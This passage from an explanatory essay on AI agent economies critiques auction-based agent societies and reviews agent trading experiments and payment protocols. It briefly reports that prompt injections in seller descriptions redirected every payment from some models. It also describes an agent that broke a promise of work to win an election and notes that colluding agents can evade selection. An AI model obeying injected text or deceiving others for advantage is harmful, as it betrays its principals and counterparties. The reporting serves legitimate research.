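| Planner | 2 to the house | 3 from the executor | +1 | +1 |
| Executor | 3 to the planner | 4 from the verifier | +1 | +1 |
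| Verifier | 4 to the executor | The reward, if any | +6 | −4 |

If the answer is right, the three gains and the house's 2 add up to the full reward of 10. The planner gets part of the credit, as in any bucket brigade.

If the answer is wrong, only the verifier loses money, even when the plan was at fault. The other agents lose money only after repeated failures. Suppose each agent starts with 9, and ignore rent and newcomers. After two failures the verifier has 1 and the others have 11 each. The third failure bankrupts the verifier. The program deletes it, resets the survivors to the 11 they had before the task, and runs the task again. Now nobody buys the executor's work, so the executor loses 3 on each failure and goes bankrupt on the sixth task. After that, the planner loses 2 on each failure.

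The agent at fault loses money sooner if the verifier is selective. If the verifier buys the executor's work only when it looks sound, bad work goes unsold and the executor loses 3 on the first failure. An executor that refuses bad plans does the same to the planner. Much therefore depends on how well each agent judges the work it is about to pay for.

One agent's bankruptcy can also cause undeserved losses for another. Under the published formula, a newcomer with no rivals bids only the small increment above zero. If the only verifier goes bankrupt and its replacement bids 0.1, the executor receives 0.1 for work that cost it 3, so it loses 2.9 on every task, even those that earn the full reward.

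### Five kinds of task

Most of the agents in the tests were designed to do only part of the job, so that any success would have to come from the group.

- **Mathematics.** A planner, an executor and a verifier solved competition problems from a collection called MATH. Each could write only 64 to 256 tokens at a time. They trained on 100 problems, from easy to hard.
- **Financial research.** Agents answered questions about company filings using four tools, with one tool per agent. They trained on 30 questions and took a test of 20.
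- **Scientific research.** Agents with four roles worked on open-ended research questions, 40 for training and 20 for the test.
- **Chip design.** Agents looked for efficient ways to run 24 parts of an image-recognition network on a chip. The score is the energy used multiplied by the time taken.
- **Cloudcast.** Agents rewrote a program that sends data between cloud-computing regions, with the aim of lowering the cost.

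One comparison system was a complete agent, which had every tool and did the whole task alone. Another was GEA, in which complete agents improve by sharing experience. On Cloudcast, the comparison system was OpenEvolve, a program that has a model repeatedly rewrite code. The table shows the headline results next to the means.

| Task | Headline result | Mean | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Llama 3.1 8B | 57.0% | 43.9% | Complete agent, 51.9% |
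| Mathematics, Gemma 2 9B | 45.1% | Not reported | Complete agent, 44.3% |
| Financial research | 60.0% | 52.5% | Complete agent, 45.0%; GEA, 50.0% |
| Scientific research | 20.0% | 8.5% | GEA, 5.0% at best, 1.8% on average |
| Chip design (lower is better) | 39.3 | Not reported | Complete agent, 43.1 |
| Cloudcast (lower is better) | 657 | 673 | OpenEvolve, 930 |

The Llama society started at 15.9% and reached 57.0% in its best run, but Qi and colleagues' breakdown gives a mean of 43.9%, eight points below the complete agent. It is unclear what this mean covers. If it averages finished runs, a typical society did worse than one agent. If it averages checkpoints during training, it includes early, weak versions of the society, and a fully trained one may do better than 43.9%.

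The comparison has other problems. The 51.9% is an officially reported score for the model, and Qi and colleagues did not rerun the test. The complete agent also did not get to improve its prompt on 100 practice problems. With Gemma, the society's lead was less than a point. *Building an Economy of AI Minds* (John, 2026), an article from the Harvard institute where some of the team work, repeats the 57% without giving the mean.

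The two research tests are small. With 20 questions, each correct answer is worth five percentage points. In finance, a score of 60% is 12 correct answers. GEA and a group of debating agents got 10 each, and the complete agent got 9. The society's mean of 52.5% is half a question ahead of GEA and the debating agents.

In science, the headline scores of 20% and 5% represent four correct answers and one, and each is the system's best score at any checkpoint. A society with a constant 8.5% chance of answering each question correctly would still score 20% or more at about one checkpoint in twelve. The mean scores, 8.5% and 1.8%, are a fairer comparison and still favour the society, but by little more than one question.

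The chip result, an average over 24 problems, depends heavily on what the society is compared with. In their summary, Qi and colleagues compare its score of 39.3 with 80.2 for DOSA, a specialised method that uses no language model. A complete single agent with the same model scored 43.1, achieving about nine-tenths of that improvement. The society improved on the single agent's score by about 9%.

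On Cloudcast, the society cut the cost from 1,035 to an average of 673 over three attempts. OpenEvolve's 930 is a weak standard for judging that result. *Let the Barbarians In* (2025) ran OpenEvolve three times with the larger model GPT-5, averaging 926.9 with a standard deviation of 170.7. In the same tests, a rival program, GEPA, averaged 689.9, and the best solution designed by people cost 626.24. *EvoX* (2026) reports an average of 659.00 with GPT-5 for a baseline labelled only "Random". By October 2026, three programs in *Meta-Reflective Evolution Effectively Improves Production AI Systems* (2026) had finished close to 618. Qi and colleagues used the small GPT-5 mini, so 673 is respectable, but it does not show that auctions are a better way to search for programs.

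None of the tests gave the society and the single agent equal computing power, so extra computation may explain some of the gains. Every agent has to run its wake-up test at every step. In one science task, 14 agents were alive and the society finished in three steps, which could mean 42 wake-up tests for three actions. John reports that the team plans to compare a society, a stronger model and a single model with more computation per problem, all on the same budget.

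### Which parts of the economy matter

Qi and colleagues also removed parts of the economy one at a time and repeated the finance test.

| Version | Mean | Best |
|---|---|---|
| Full economy | 52.5% | 65.0% |
| No auction | 48.0% | 58.5% |
| No copies of rich agents | 33.5% | 60.0% |
| No corrected versions of failed agents | 26.0% | 40.0% |
| Complete agent | 45.0% | 45.0% |

Removing the auction lowered the mean by 4.5 points, slightly less than one question. Removing either way of creating new agents lowered it by at least 19 points and left the society worse than a single agent. On this evidence, the society improved mainly by rewriting prompts after successes and failures, and the auction may have added little or nothing.

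On mathematics, the researchers varied the rent and rewards. The mean score was 41.8% with ten times the rent, 39.0% with a fifth of the rewards and 40.9% with four times the rewards, compared with 43.9% for the original settings. The economy therefore still works fairly well when the amounts are badly chosen. The best score fell further, from 57% to between 44% and 47%, but a best score depends more on luck.

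The record of one Cloudcast run illustrates what the new prompts contain. The original evaluator asked for a score whenever the code had changed, which used up costly evaluations on edits that made no difference. Its successor first checked that the program ran and estimated whether the score was likely to improve. Other newcomers learned to look for missing parts before a build, to reread a file after editing it and to prefer small edits when unsure. The saving relative to the starting program rose from 1.5% in the first episode to 36.5% at the peak. These lessons are habits of careful programming, not specific to routing data, and a single agent could presumably use them as well.

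In science, most of the successes involved descendants of one executor, whose prompt grew from four instructions to eight. The added instructions included comparing the number of equations with the number of unknowns and substituting the answer back into the original equations. Qi and colleagues suggest that these additions reduced the need for separate checking and so shortened the chains of agents. They point to an early success that took ten steps and a later one that took three.

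Their full list of ten successes doesn't show such a trend. The first five averaged 5.0 steps and the last five averaged 4.8. An early success took three steps, and one near the end took ten. The tasks also range from superconducting circuits to protein purification, so chain length may depend mostly on the question.

People also designed more of the workflow than the phrase "without centralized control" suggests. The researchers wrote the starting roles. In the science test, one rule restricted agents with the same role from acting in a row, and another let only agents with the final-answer role give the final answer. On Cloudcast, only "finalizers" could bid near the end of a task. The agents chose the order of work within these limits.

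### Are the bids prices?

A price in Hayek's sense changes when conditions change. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and people use less of it without knowing why. The bids in this economy can't change this way, because the program fixes their amounts in advance. An agent bids the same amount for a question it can answer easily as for one it can barely attempt. John writes that agents estimate whether they are well suited to a task and "place bids accordingly", but they decide only whether to bid.

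Qi and colleagues also tried letting the language model name its own bid, setting bids in proportion to wealth as in Holland's design, and giving every agent the same bid. They report that frozen bids worked best, but give no scores for the other schemes. They also cite Baum's finding that adjustable bids can produce speculative bubbles, in which agents pay increasingly high prices because they expect the next buyer to pay even more.

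Their case for calling this a market rests on the whole population. An agent that bids more than its turn is worth loses money and disappears. An agent that bids less makes a profit, so the program copies it, and the copy enters with a slightly higher bid. The highest surviving bid should therefore creep up towards the true value. Qi and colleagues prove that in the long run

*V** − ε ≤ β ≤ *V**,

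where β is the highest bid among agents that survive and keep winning in a given situation, *V** is what a turn is worth to the best available agent, and ε is the largest increment a newcomer can add. The proof assumes that the same situation recurs forever, that the payoffs do not drift, and that new agents close to the best possible keep arriving while bids are too low.

The experiments were far too short to meet those conditions. Suppose the verifier's turn is worth 10, the top bid is 4 and each new verifier raises it by 0.1. It would take about 60 new verifiers for the bid to reach the true value. The published record of the Cloudcast run lists only eight revised prompts across four roles. The bids in these societies probably reflected the order in which agents arrived more than the value of their work.

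At the limit, a verifier in the example above that expected 10 would pay the executor almost 10. The executor could then pay the planner almost 10, and the planner would pay about the same to the house. The house would end up with nearly the whole reward, and no agent would earn much for good work. Economists expect profits to shrink like this in a competitive market, but here the program also uses profit to choose which agents to copy.

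The entry rule also matters for another of the study's claims. Qi and colleagues added an agent with all four tools to the finance society to see whether it would take over. It multiplied briefly around the eleventh task and then shrank back to a single agent, while the specialists in company filings and web search grew to between five and eight agents each. The researchers conclude that the market favours agents with precise, narrow skills. That may be true, but a specialist that arrives after the generalist automatically outbids it when the two compete for the specialist's first turn, whether or not the specialist is better. A specialist with poor results would eventually go bankrupt, but the run had only 30 tasks.

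An auction can give agents a better reason to reveal what a turn is worth. *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (2025) describes a later version of Baum's design in which the winner pays the second-highest bid. Its designers proved that if agents choose their bids, the market has an equilibrium in which they together follow the best possible course of action.

The agents in Economy of Minds don't choose their bids, and they don't need to know their balances or want money. The program keeps the prompts that earn money, so the economy works more by selection than by incentive. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that this selection can fail to remove colluding agents. Payments within a colluding group cancel out, so the group can survive as long as it earns enough from outside.

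### Exchange without economic instructions

In Economy of Minds, the program makes every payment and no agent can refuse. In *AI Agent Economics*, Zhang and Shang (2026) asked whether agents would start exchanging things if they were able to but not told to. In an early precedent, *Money as a Medium of Exchange in an Economy*, economists simulated eight economies whose agents learned by a bucket brigade, and in one of them a token with no value of its own came into use as money. Those agents were designed to trade, but Zhang and Shang's had other work to do.

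The experiment used 24 small worlds, half with GPT models and half with DeepSeek. Each world had six identical agents and lasted up to 25 days. An agent started with 38 units of energy, lost 3 a day and another 0.08 for every call to its model, and dropped out when its energy reached zero. The only new energy came from three computer-security puzzles a day, worth 14, 22 and 34 units if an automatic checker accepted the solution. Agents could send messages, hold elections and give each other energy. They had an instruction to survive but none to trade, share or keep promises.

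In the 12 main worlds, agents made 86 transfers totaling 135 units, an average of about 1.6 units, or half a day's charge. Of these, 34 were rescues of agents that lacked the energy for the next day's charge, and 30 of the recipients were still active a day later. There were also 18 loans, which Zhang and Shang counted only if the agents spoke of a debt and the borrower sent energy back within a day. Two of the 12 worlds had no transfers.

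These economies consumed more than they produced. The agents solved 62 puzzles, worth 944 units, but their 18,349 model calls cost about 1,470. Agents stayed active for 11 days on average, while an agent that did nothing would have lasted 12.

The clearest trades involved the power to assign work. In six of the main worlds, the agents elected an "allocator" that assigned the puzzles. In the other six they held the same election, but the winner was a figurehead and software assigned the puzzles at random. Candidates promised puzzles to particular voters ten times in the worlds with an allocator and never in those with a figurehead. In three cases, the request was followed by the vote, the victory and the promised puzzle. In another world, an agent offered a rival one of the three puzzles for its support, won, and gave all three to others. It later admitted, "I made you a promise and I broke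 it".

Giving an allocator real power over the puzzles also made the agents less equal. Zhang and Shang measured inequality in both work and energy with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same and approaches 1 when one member has everything. The average of the two coefficients was 0.085 higher with an allocator, mostly because energy was less evenly spread. But worlds with an allocator had fewer days without any work assigned, and the longest period an agent went without a puzzle was shorter. The result only just met the standard the researchers had set in advance (p = 0.025), and it is based on six worlds of each kind.

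Agents in four further worlds were not told to survive but still made 46 transfers, so the instruction was not the main cause. Scarcity mattered much more. In another four worlds, energy was only a number on the screen, and running out had no consequences. Transfers fell from 41 in the matching worlds to 1, while promises of puzzles rose from 9 to 36. Agents stopped rescuing each other but kept competing for work they no longer needed.

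The averages combine models that behaved very differently. The two GPT worlds accounted for 39 of the 40 transfers that disappeared when energy lost its value. The two DeepSeek worlds had made at most two transfers to begin with. All of the increase in promises came from DeepSeek. In these few worlds, GPT agents mostly gave each other energy, while DeepSeek agents mostly bargained over work. Whether scarcity leads to exchange, and to what kind, seems to depend on the model.

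Zhang and Shang also conclude that agents need productive work before they will exchange anything, because the agents in a single world with no puzzles sent 83 messages and made no transfers. Those agents still had energy when they hit a separate limit on model calls and dropped out, so a gift of energy could not have kept any of them in. Energy was the only thing they could give, and they may have made no transfers because none of them was short of it.

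## Agents that buy and sell for people

In December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees had Claude agents trade their belongings among them for real money. The agents closed 186 deals, and owners whose agents ran on a stronger model got better prices. Microsoft researchers had already found, in a larger simulated market, that agents seldom compare offers, even though doing so normally protects poor negotiators. Researchers at Google DeepMind have suggested giving every user's agent the same budget, which would correct for differences in users' wealth but not in their agents' skill.

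### A classified market in one office

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week of trading among volunteers in the company's San Francisco office. Each volunteer had a budget of $100. Afterwards, Anthropic gave each of them a gift card for $100 plus what they had earned, minus what they had spent.

Claude first interviewed each volunteer for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. The answers went into the agent's system prompt, the standing instructions a model reads before anything else.

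The market was a channel on Slack, a workplace messaging service. Software picked agents at random to take turns, and on its turn an agent could advertise an item, make an offer or close a deal. In one run, a seller's agent listed an old folding bike for about $75. The buyer's agent, whose owner had told it to talk like a cowboy down on his luck, pointed out the bike's faults and offered $55. The seller's agent suggested $65 and the buyer's agent accepted. Owners could not step in or approve a price. Anthropic does not recommend this arrangement outside an experiment.

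The 186 deals came from more than 500 listed items and were worth just over $4,000 in total. The owners then met and exchanged the goods. One of them received a snowboard identical to his own, because his agent had worked out his taste but not what he already owned.

A follow-up, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), measured how much an agent can learn about its owner from a short conversation. Employees in six offices sent agents to trade books. After a five-minute chat, each agent also ranked ten books, and its order matched its owner's on 61% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Anthropic considers this good for such a short chat, but found that the market fell short mainly because agents knew too little about their owners, not because they traded badly.

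### What a stronger model was worth

Anthropic ran four parallel versions of the Project Deal market. In two of them, including the one that counted, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then a frontier model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model.

| Measure | Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | p-value |
|---|---|---|
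| Deals per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance of selling a listed item | 6.6 points higher | 0.057 |
| Price when selling the same item | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price when buying the same item | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |

In the real run, the average participant took part in 5.4 deals, so two more is a large difference. If the two price effects add together, an item costs $5.13 more when Opus sells it to Haiku than when Haiku sells it to Opus, which is about a quarter of the $20.05 average price across all runs. A lab-grown ruby sold for $65 through an Opus agent and for $35 through a Haiku agent, which had asked for $40.

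Anthropic also reports that the average price was $24.18 when Opus sold to Haiku and $18.63 when both agents were Opus. Changing only the buyer's model has an estimated effect of $2.45, so more than half of that $5.55 gap probably reflects differences in the goods traded. Anthropic acknowledges that the estimates for identical items are also limited because agents chose their own deals. If Opus agents found better opportunities, those estimates overstate how well they bargained.

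The weaker Haiku agents probably did not reduce the total number of deals. The four runs produced 782 deals, and the three that didn't count, two of which mixed Haiku and Opus agents, averaged 199. People with Haiku agents seem to have lost deals to people with Opus agents.

An owner's instructions mattered much less than the model. Some participants told their agents to bargain hard and others wanted to seem nice, but Anthropic found that these styles had no statistically significant effect on sales or prices. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, almost entirely because they had set higher asking prices in their interviews. For Project Swap, Anthropic reran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions, and the model again mattered more than the instructions.

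Other experiments leave the size and even the direction of the advantage uncertain. In the simulated negotiations of *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), buyers with weaker agents paid roughly 2% more than buyers whose agents were as strong as the seller's, whereas the $2.45 in Project Deal is about 12% of the average price. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of supply-chain bargaining, found an advantage for the weaker model. Even after accounting for its failed and irrational deals, GPT-4o-mini, a small older model, earned its buyer an expected $2,782, while GPT-5.2 earned $2,059. GPT-5.2 tended towards a balanced split.

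A model may therefore be a better negotiator and still get its owner a worse deal if its training inclines it to settle in the middle. Developers have some control over this inclination. Loupia (2026) reports in *Les agents IA négocient à votre place* that Anthropic, before sending out its own agents to negotiate, is consulting law firms on how they defend a client without crushing the other side.

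### Whether the owners noticed

After the trading, participants ranked their results from all four runs without knowing which model had represented them in each. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other. Seventeen preferred the Opus result and 11 the Haiku result, a split that chance could easily produce. Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 on a seven-point fairness scale, and deals by Haiku agents averaged 4.06.

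Anthropic concludes that people with worse agents may not realise they are losing out, which is plausible, but 28 people are too few to establish it. Even if 70% of all owners would prefer their Opus result, a test of this size would detect the preference only about half the time. The fairness scale also ran from unfair to one party to unfair to the other, with 4 in the middle, so deals that were lopsided in opposite directions could cancel out in an average.

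Participants may also have cared more about what they got than about two or three dollars. Outside an experiment, people would have even less information for judging their agent, because nobody sees the deal that a different agent would have made.

### A market with 300 sellers

Project Deal had one seller for most goods. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), by a team mostly from Microsoft, simulated markets in which many sellers competed. In the larger version, 100 customers and 300 businesses each had their own agent. The businesses were either Mexican restaurants or building contractors. A customer's agent could search for businesses, ask them questions, receive offers and pay.

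Each customer wanted one to three items and one or two extras, such as live music. A purchase had value only if it satisfied the whole request. The researchers set that value at twice the average price of the items and subtracted what the customer paid to get the customer's gain. Suppose a customer wants a dish that costs $11 on average, at a restaurant with live music. Buying it for $12 at a restaurant with music leaves the customer 22 − 12 = $10 better off. Buying it for $9 at a restaurant without music leaves the customer $9 worse off, because the purchase has no value.

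The team tested models including GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5, along with smaller open models. When the software gave an agent the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini came close to the best possible result. When agents had to write their own searches, the commercial models did worse. They still beat a rule that picked the cheapest restaurant with the right menu and ignored the extras, so asking questions helped somewhat.

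When the first search returned 100 businesses instead of three, the customers' total gain fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (which ran with minimal reasoning) and 65.4% with Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, regardless of how many the search returned. Gemini contacted all of them but did not get better results.

Bansal and colleagues suspect that long lists lead agents to talk to unsuitable businesses, whose offers then arrive first. Every model strongly favoured the first offer it received, accepting it between 60% and 100% of the time and almost never accepting the third. The researchers describe a 10- to 30-fold advantage for speed over quality, although the smallest gap, when GPT-4.1 chose contractors, was 60% against 13.3%, or 4.5-fold.

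"Over quality" may be too strong for that test. The team used three identical businesses to measure the effect of list position. If the offers in the timing test were also identical, a customer lost nothing by taking the first, and the result shows only that speed decides which of several equal offers a customer accepts. The losses from longer lists are better evidence that hasty acceptance costs money, because the businesses in those lists differed.

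The team also let businesses cheat in their descriptions by using fake awards, invented reviews, scare stories about rivals, and weaker or stronger prompt injections. Sonnet 4.5 was practically immune. GPT-4.1 and Gemini mostly resisted, though the stronger injection worked on Gemini in the restaurant market. With GPT-4o and two small open models, injections often sent every payment to the business that used them. Resisting lies and comparing offers seem to be separate skills, because Sonnet 4.5 was among the models that took the first offer every time under some conditions.

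### Do newer models shop better?

Several studies from 2026 test the same weaknesses in newer models, though none reruns the Magentic market. *PriceBench* (2026) measures what booking agents prefer, but counts a model's choices as evidence of preference only if the model passes a test for the first-offer effect. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) still found a strong bias towards options that come first. It also expresses the effect of marketing in money. If an agent picks a $105 kettle with a "bestseller" badge as often as the same kettle at $100 without one, the badge is worth $5 to the seller.

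*CAVEAT* (2026) ran GPT-5.6 Sol, on its low setting, through 20 shopping tasks three times each. In a neutral shop, the model made the best purchase in all 60 runs. In a shop that used eight techniques to steer it, it did so in only 31. What the shop showed first affected the model's choices much more than sales talk did. Sponsored placement alone reduced the number of best purchases to 38, and a ranking that favoured certain products reduced it to 45, while scarcity warnings and popularity claims alone reduced it only to 59.

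Sales talk can still decide which of several similar products a model recommends. In *Incumbent Advantage* (2026), a made-up brand with the same specifications as a real one could end the real brand's dominance in recommendations 50% to 73% of the time by adding customer testimonials or claims of authority, such as clinical trials. Trusting a clinical trial is reasonable if it took place, but the models had only the seller's word that it did.

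With car repairs and some other services, the seller knows what the customer needs and the customer does not. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) used GPT-5.1 agents as both buyers and sellers in such a market. When the parties met only once and sellers had no legal liability, trade largely broke down. When they met repeatedly, sellers got away with widespread fraud because buyers looked mostly at prices. Instructing sellers to care about others made them more honest but did not improve how they set prices.

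### How skill turns into money

Suppose a seller would accept $10 for a lamp and a buyer would pay up to $30. Any price in between leaves both better off, and together they gain $20. Write *s* for the seller's minimum, *b* for the buyer's maximum and θ for the share of the gain that the seller's agent secures. The price is then

*p* = *s* + θ(*b* − *s*).

Equally skilled agents might settle at θ = 0.5, a price of $20. If the seller's agent is more skilled and raises θ to 0.6, the price is $22. Both people still benefit from the trade, but the buyer pays the seller $2 more. A buyer whose agent makes 500 such purchases a year pays an extra $1,000.

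Competition would normally limit this. A supermarket charges good and bad hagglers the same price, and if a second seller offers the lamp for $20.50, the first cannot get $22. But the buyer's agent has to wait for the second offer and compare the two, which the agents in the Magentic market usually failed to do. A weak agent can therefore lose its owner money both by bargaining badly and by not looking elsewhere.

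The loss also tends to fall on people with less money if better agents cost more. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, expect the speed of agents to worsen this. They foresee "high-frequency negotiation", modelled on high-frequency share trading, in which agents bargain constantly over small advantages. An agent could haggle over every purchase, rather than the few a person haggles over each year, so even a small difference in skill would add up.

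### An economy with a border

Tomašev and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, propose that people design agent economies instead of letting them grow unplanned. They classify them by origin (planned or spontaneous) and by permeability, meaning how easily money and shocks pass between the agent economy and the human one. The Magentic market, with its simulated restaurants, was planned and sealed off. Project Deal was planned but permeable because its goods and money were real, although a $100 budget and a one-week limit kept any damage small.

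They expect that, by default, an agent economy will emerge spontaneously and be highly permeable, with agents joining the existing economy. As a warning, they cite the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading contributed to a sudden collapse in share prices. Hadfield and Koh note that the crash wiped out about $1 trillion in 15 minutes.

A separate currency could act as a partial barrier. If agents pay each other in credits that buy only computing time, a crash in the value of credits delays some computing jobs but doesn't affect anyone's ability to pay rent. Total separation would make the agents' economy useless, because its results have to reach people. Tomašev and colleagues therefore imagine supervised exchange between credits and ordinary money. They also point out that no single company or government controls how separate the whole system is from the human economy. A firm that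 kept its agents behind a barrier would lose business to firms that didn't.

### Three slots, two users

In an economy where agents buy and sell for people, every user could start with the same number of credits and bid them, through an agent, for shared resources such as computing power, access to data or a place at the front of a queue. The idea comes from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who imagined shipwreck survivors dividing up an island by auction, each with an equal number of clamshells to bid.

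Suppose Ana and Ben both want the same three slots on a shared computer. Ana values the slots equally, but Ben has a noon deadline, so he wants the morning slot most. Each has an agent that divides their whole budget among the slots according to how much they want each one. The highest bidder for a slot wins it and pays. The table shows the bids when Ana has $300 and Ben has $100, and then when each has 100 credits.

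| Slot | Ana, cash | Ben, cash | Ana, credits | Ben, credits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning | **100** | 60 | 34 | **60** |
| Afternoon | **100** | 30 | **33** | 30 |
| Evening | **100** | 10 | **33** | 10 |

If they bid with cash, Ana wins every slot, including the morning one, which Ben badly needs and she values no more than the others. If they bid with credits instead, Ben gets the morning slot and Ana gets the rest. A high bid in credits shows how much someone wants a slot compared with other slots, not how rich they are.

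Dworkin's standard of fairness is the envy test, which an auction passes if nobody would swap their purchases and leftover currency for anyone else's. Assume a slot is worth to each person what they were willing to bid for it, and each leftover credit is worth 1. Ben has a slot worth 60 to him and 40 credits, for a total of 100. He values Ana's two slots at 40 and she has 34 credits left, for a total of 74, so he would not swap. Ana would not swap either, because her own holdings are worth 100 to her and Ben's are worth 74.

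A better agent that could predict Ben's bids would bid only 31 credits for the afternoon and 11 for the evening, so Ana would get the same two slots for 42 credits instead of 66. If unspent credits carry over, she would start the next auction with 24 more credits. Equal credits limit this advantage, because outbidding Ben for all three slots would take 61 + 31 + 11 = 103 credits, and she has 100.

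Charging winners the second-highest bid would remove this saving, since Ana would pay 30 and 10 without predicting anything. But an agent with a fixed budget could still gain by judging better where to concentrate its bids.

Ben's own agent can also make bids that hurt him. Suppose it fails to pick up his deadline when it interviews him, and bids 30 for the morning, 30 for the afternoon and 40 for the evening. Ana's original bids then win the morning and the afternoon, and Ben pays 40 credits for an evening slot worth 10 to him. Given the 61% figure from Project Swap, this mistake is realistic.

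Tomašev and colleagues concede that more capable agents may bid more cleverly or make better use of what they win, and that unfair competition is unlikely to produce fair results. Their auction also leaves out people who have no agent or don't want one.

An equal-credit scheme also has to stop users from selling their credits for money. If Ana can buy 50 of Ben's credits for dollars, she has 150 and he has 50. She bids 50 on each slot, he bids 30, 15 and 5, and she wins all three. Ben may be glad of the money, but the slots go to the richer user, just as they did when the two bid cash. The scheme also wouldn't help the owner of the folding bike, because it covers a shared pool of resources, not things people already own.

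### What economists cannot yet predict

Standard economic theory assumes that buyers choose what they want. An agent can only approximate what its owner wants, and Hadfield and Koh distinguish two consequences. The owner may get the wrong goods, as with the second snowboard. If enough agents make mistakes, prices may also stop reflecting what people want.

The second problem disappears in a large market if the agents' mistakes are independent and cancel out on average, as when a thousand agents misjudge lamps at random, overrating some and underrating others. But if the agents are all copies of a model that takes the first offer, they will all favour the fastest seller, and its sales will be a poor guide to the quality of its lamps. The bias in the Magentic market was systematic in this way. Even so, the effect on buyers is hard to predict. Hadfield and Koh cite a theoretical model by Dai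 and Koh in which distorted choices push prices down so far that consumers gain overall, despite their agents' mistakes.

The economist Thomas Schelling observed in 1960 that people can gain by sending a negotiator who is less eager for a deal than they are. Human negotiators have their own preferences, but a developer could in principle give an AI agent any preferences. In the lamp example, a buyer whose agent refuses to pay more than $15 gets a bargain if the seller's agent is flexible. If the seller's agent also refuses anything below $25, there is no sale and the whole $20 gain is lost. Hadfield and Koh warn of a race to the bottom in which each side chooses ever tougher agents. Project Deal showed no sign of such a race, but telling Claude to bargain hard may not have committed it to walking away.

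It is also unclear which agents people will buy, because an agent's value depends on which agents everyone else has. In Project Deal, a seller who switches from Haiku to Opus gains $2.68 per item. If the buyer then switches too, the price falls by $2.45, leaving the seller with a gain of 23 cents. Both now pay for a more expensive model, and most of the benefit to each is that it offsets the other's upgrade.

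## How agents pay each other

An agent can now buy a single piece of data from another company's software within seconds, without opening an account or asking a person. The best-known system for such purchases is x402. *Who's Actually Paying?*, Hodge's (2026) analysis for the blockchain-tracing firm TRM Labs, reports that x402 had carried about $52.7 million in 198.9 million payments by September 2026. About half of that money looked like real trade, and Hodge could attribute only 0.6% to 7.5% of that half to agents. Other systems record who authorised a purchase and what earlier customers thought of the seller, but their checks don't guarantee that what the agent buys is useful.

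### One purchase, step by step

Suppose the energy consultancy's worker needs one day's electricity prices, which a data company sells for 30 cents. x402 has three participants: a client (here the worker), the server that holds the data, and a facilitator, which checks payments and passes them to a blockchain. The purchase goes as follows:

1. The worker sends an ordinary web request for the file.
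2. The server replies with the code 402, "Payment Required", and a list of the payments it accepts. One entry might be 30 cents in USDC, a stablecoin (a digital token meant to keep the value of a dollar).
3. The worker chooses an entry, signs an authorisation for 30 cents and repeats the request with the signature attached.
4. The facilitator checks the signature and transfers the money on the blockchain.
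5. The server sends the file and a receipt.

Paying through x402 takes two requests and two replies, according to Polygon's *How it works*. The web's designers reserved status code 402 for paid content in 1997. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* explains that fixed card fees made small payments uneconomic, so websites relied on advertising. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, revived the code in May 2025 with x402, which the non-profit Linux Foundation took over in April 2026.

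Circle, which issues USDC, describes x402 as a way to negotiate a payment, not as a payment system. The same messages could in principle arrange a card payment, but Hodge found that 99.6% of the money moved in USDC.

Dodo Payments' *What Is the x402 Protocol?* points out that sellers can reduce their risk by checking the authorisation, doing the work and then collecting the money. If the transfer fails, the seller has done unpaid work but still has the file. The buyer always pays before it sees what it bought.

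### Recording what the principal authorised

The x402 record proves that somebody with the worker's cryptographic key agreed to pay 30 cents, but it doesn't show whether the consultancy wanted the file. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) adds that information through mandates, which are signed records of what a principal has authorised an agent to buy or do. Google announced AP2 in September 2025 with more than 60 partners, according to Eco's *AP2 Protocol Explained*.

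The first version had an intent mandate for the buyer's conditions, a cart mandate for the final purchase and a payment mandate. *Agents of Commerce* gives the example of a buyer who wants a certain pair of running shoes as soon as they go on sale. The intent mandate would set the maximum price, the size and the colour, and the cart mandate would cover the pair the agent found.

AP2's newer specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, replaces these names. A Checkout Mandate covers what the agent buys, and a Payment Mandate covers how it pays. Each can be open, which sets conditions for a future purchase, or closed, which ties it to one finished order. Open mandates replace the old intent mandate, and a closed Checkout Mandate replaces the cart mandate.

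Suppose a manager at the consultancy approves open mandates for price data from four countries, at no more than 50 cents a file, until six o'clock. The manager approves them on a "trusted surface", a screen run by ordinary code, not a language model. The mandates name the worker's key. When the worker finds the 30-cent file, the seller sends a signed order, and the worker signs closed mandates for it. The seller's software checks the order against the manager's conditions and would refuse a 60-cent file. If the manager is present during the purchase, they can approve the finished order directly.

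A price limit of this kind is regimentation, but it covers only one order at a time. If the worker showed the same open mandates to ten sellers, each would see a valid 30-cent purchase. AP2 forbids an agent from presenting them again unless the first seller has rejected the order, but a seller cannot tell on its own whether the agent has obeyed. The credential provider, which releases the means of payment, is better placed to block the second purchase.

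AP2 also lets one company fill every role, from running the shopping agent to releasing the money. Several signatures are then less of a safeguard than they appear, because they may not come from independent parties. The specification doesn't yet cover delegation between shopping agents, such as a planner passing its buying authority to a worker.

### Checking an unknown seller

The consultancy may know nothing about the data company. ERC-8004, a draft standard for the Ethereum blockchain, would let its agent look the seller up. People from MetaMask, the Ethereum Foundation, Google and Coinbase proposed it in August 2025, as Singh (2026) notes in *ERC-8004*, a guide for developers. It has three public registries:

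- The identity registry gives each agent a number and links it to a description of its services.
- The reputation registry holds clients' scores, from 0 to 100.
- The validation registry holds the results of independent checks, for instance by someone who ran the same job again.

Graduated sanctions need a lasting public record of this kind, which the exploited members in the delegation game lacked. However, in one version of Ethereum's draft *ERC-8004*, an agent's identity is a token that its owner can transfer, so someone could buy an established agent's number along with its good scores.

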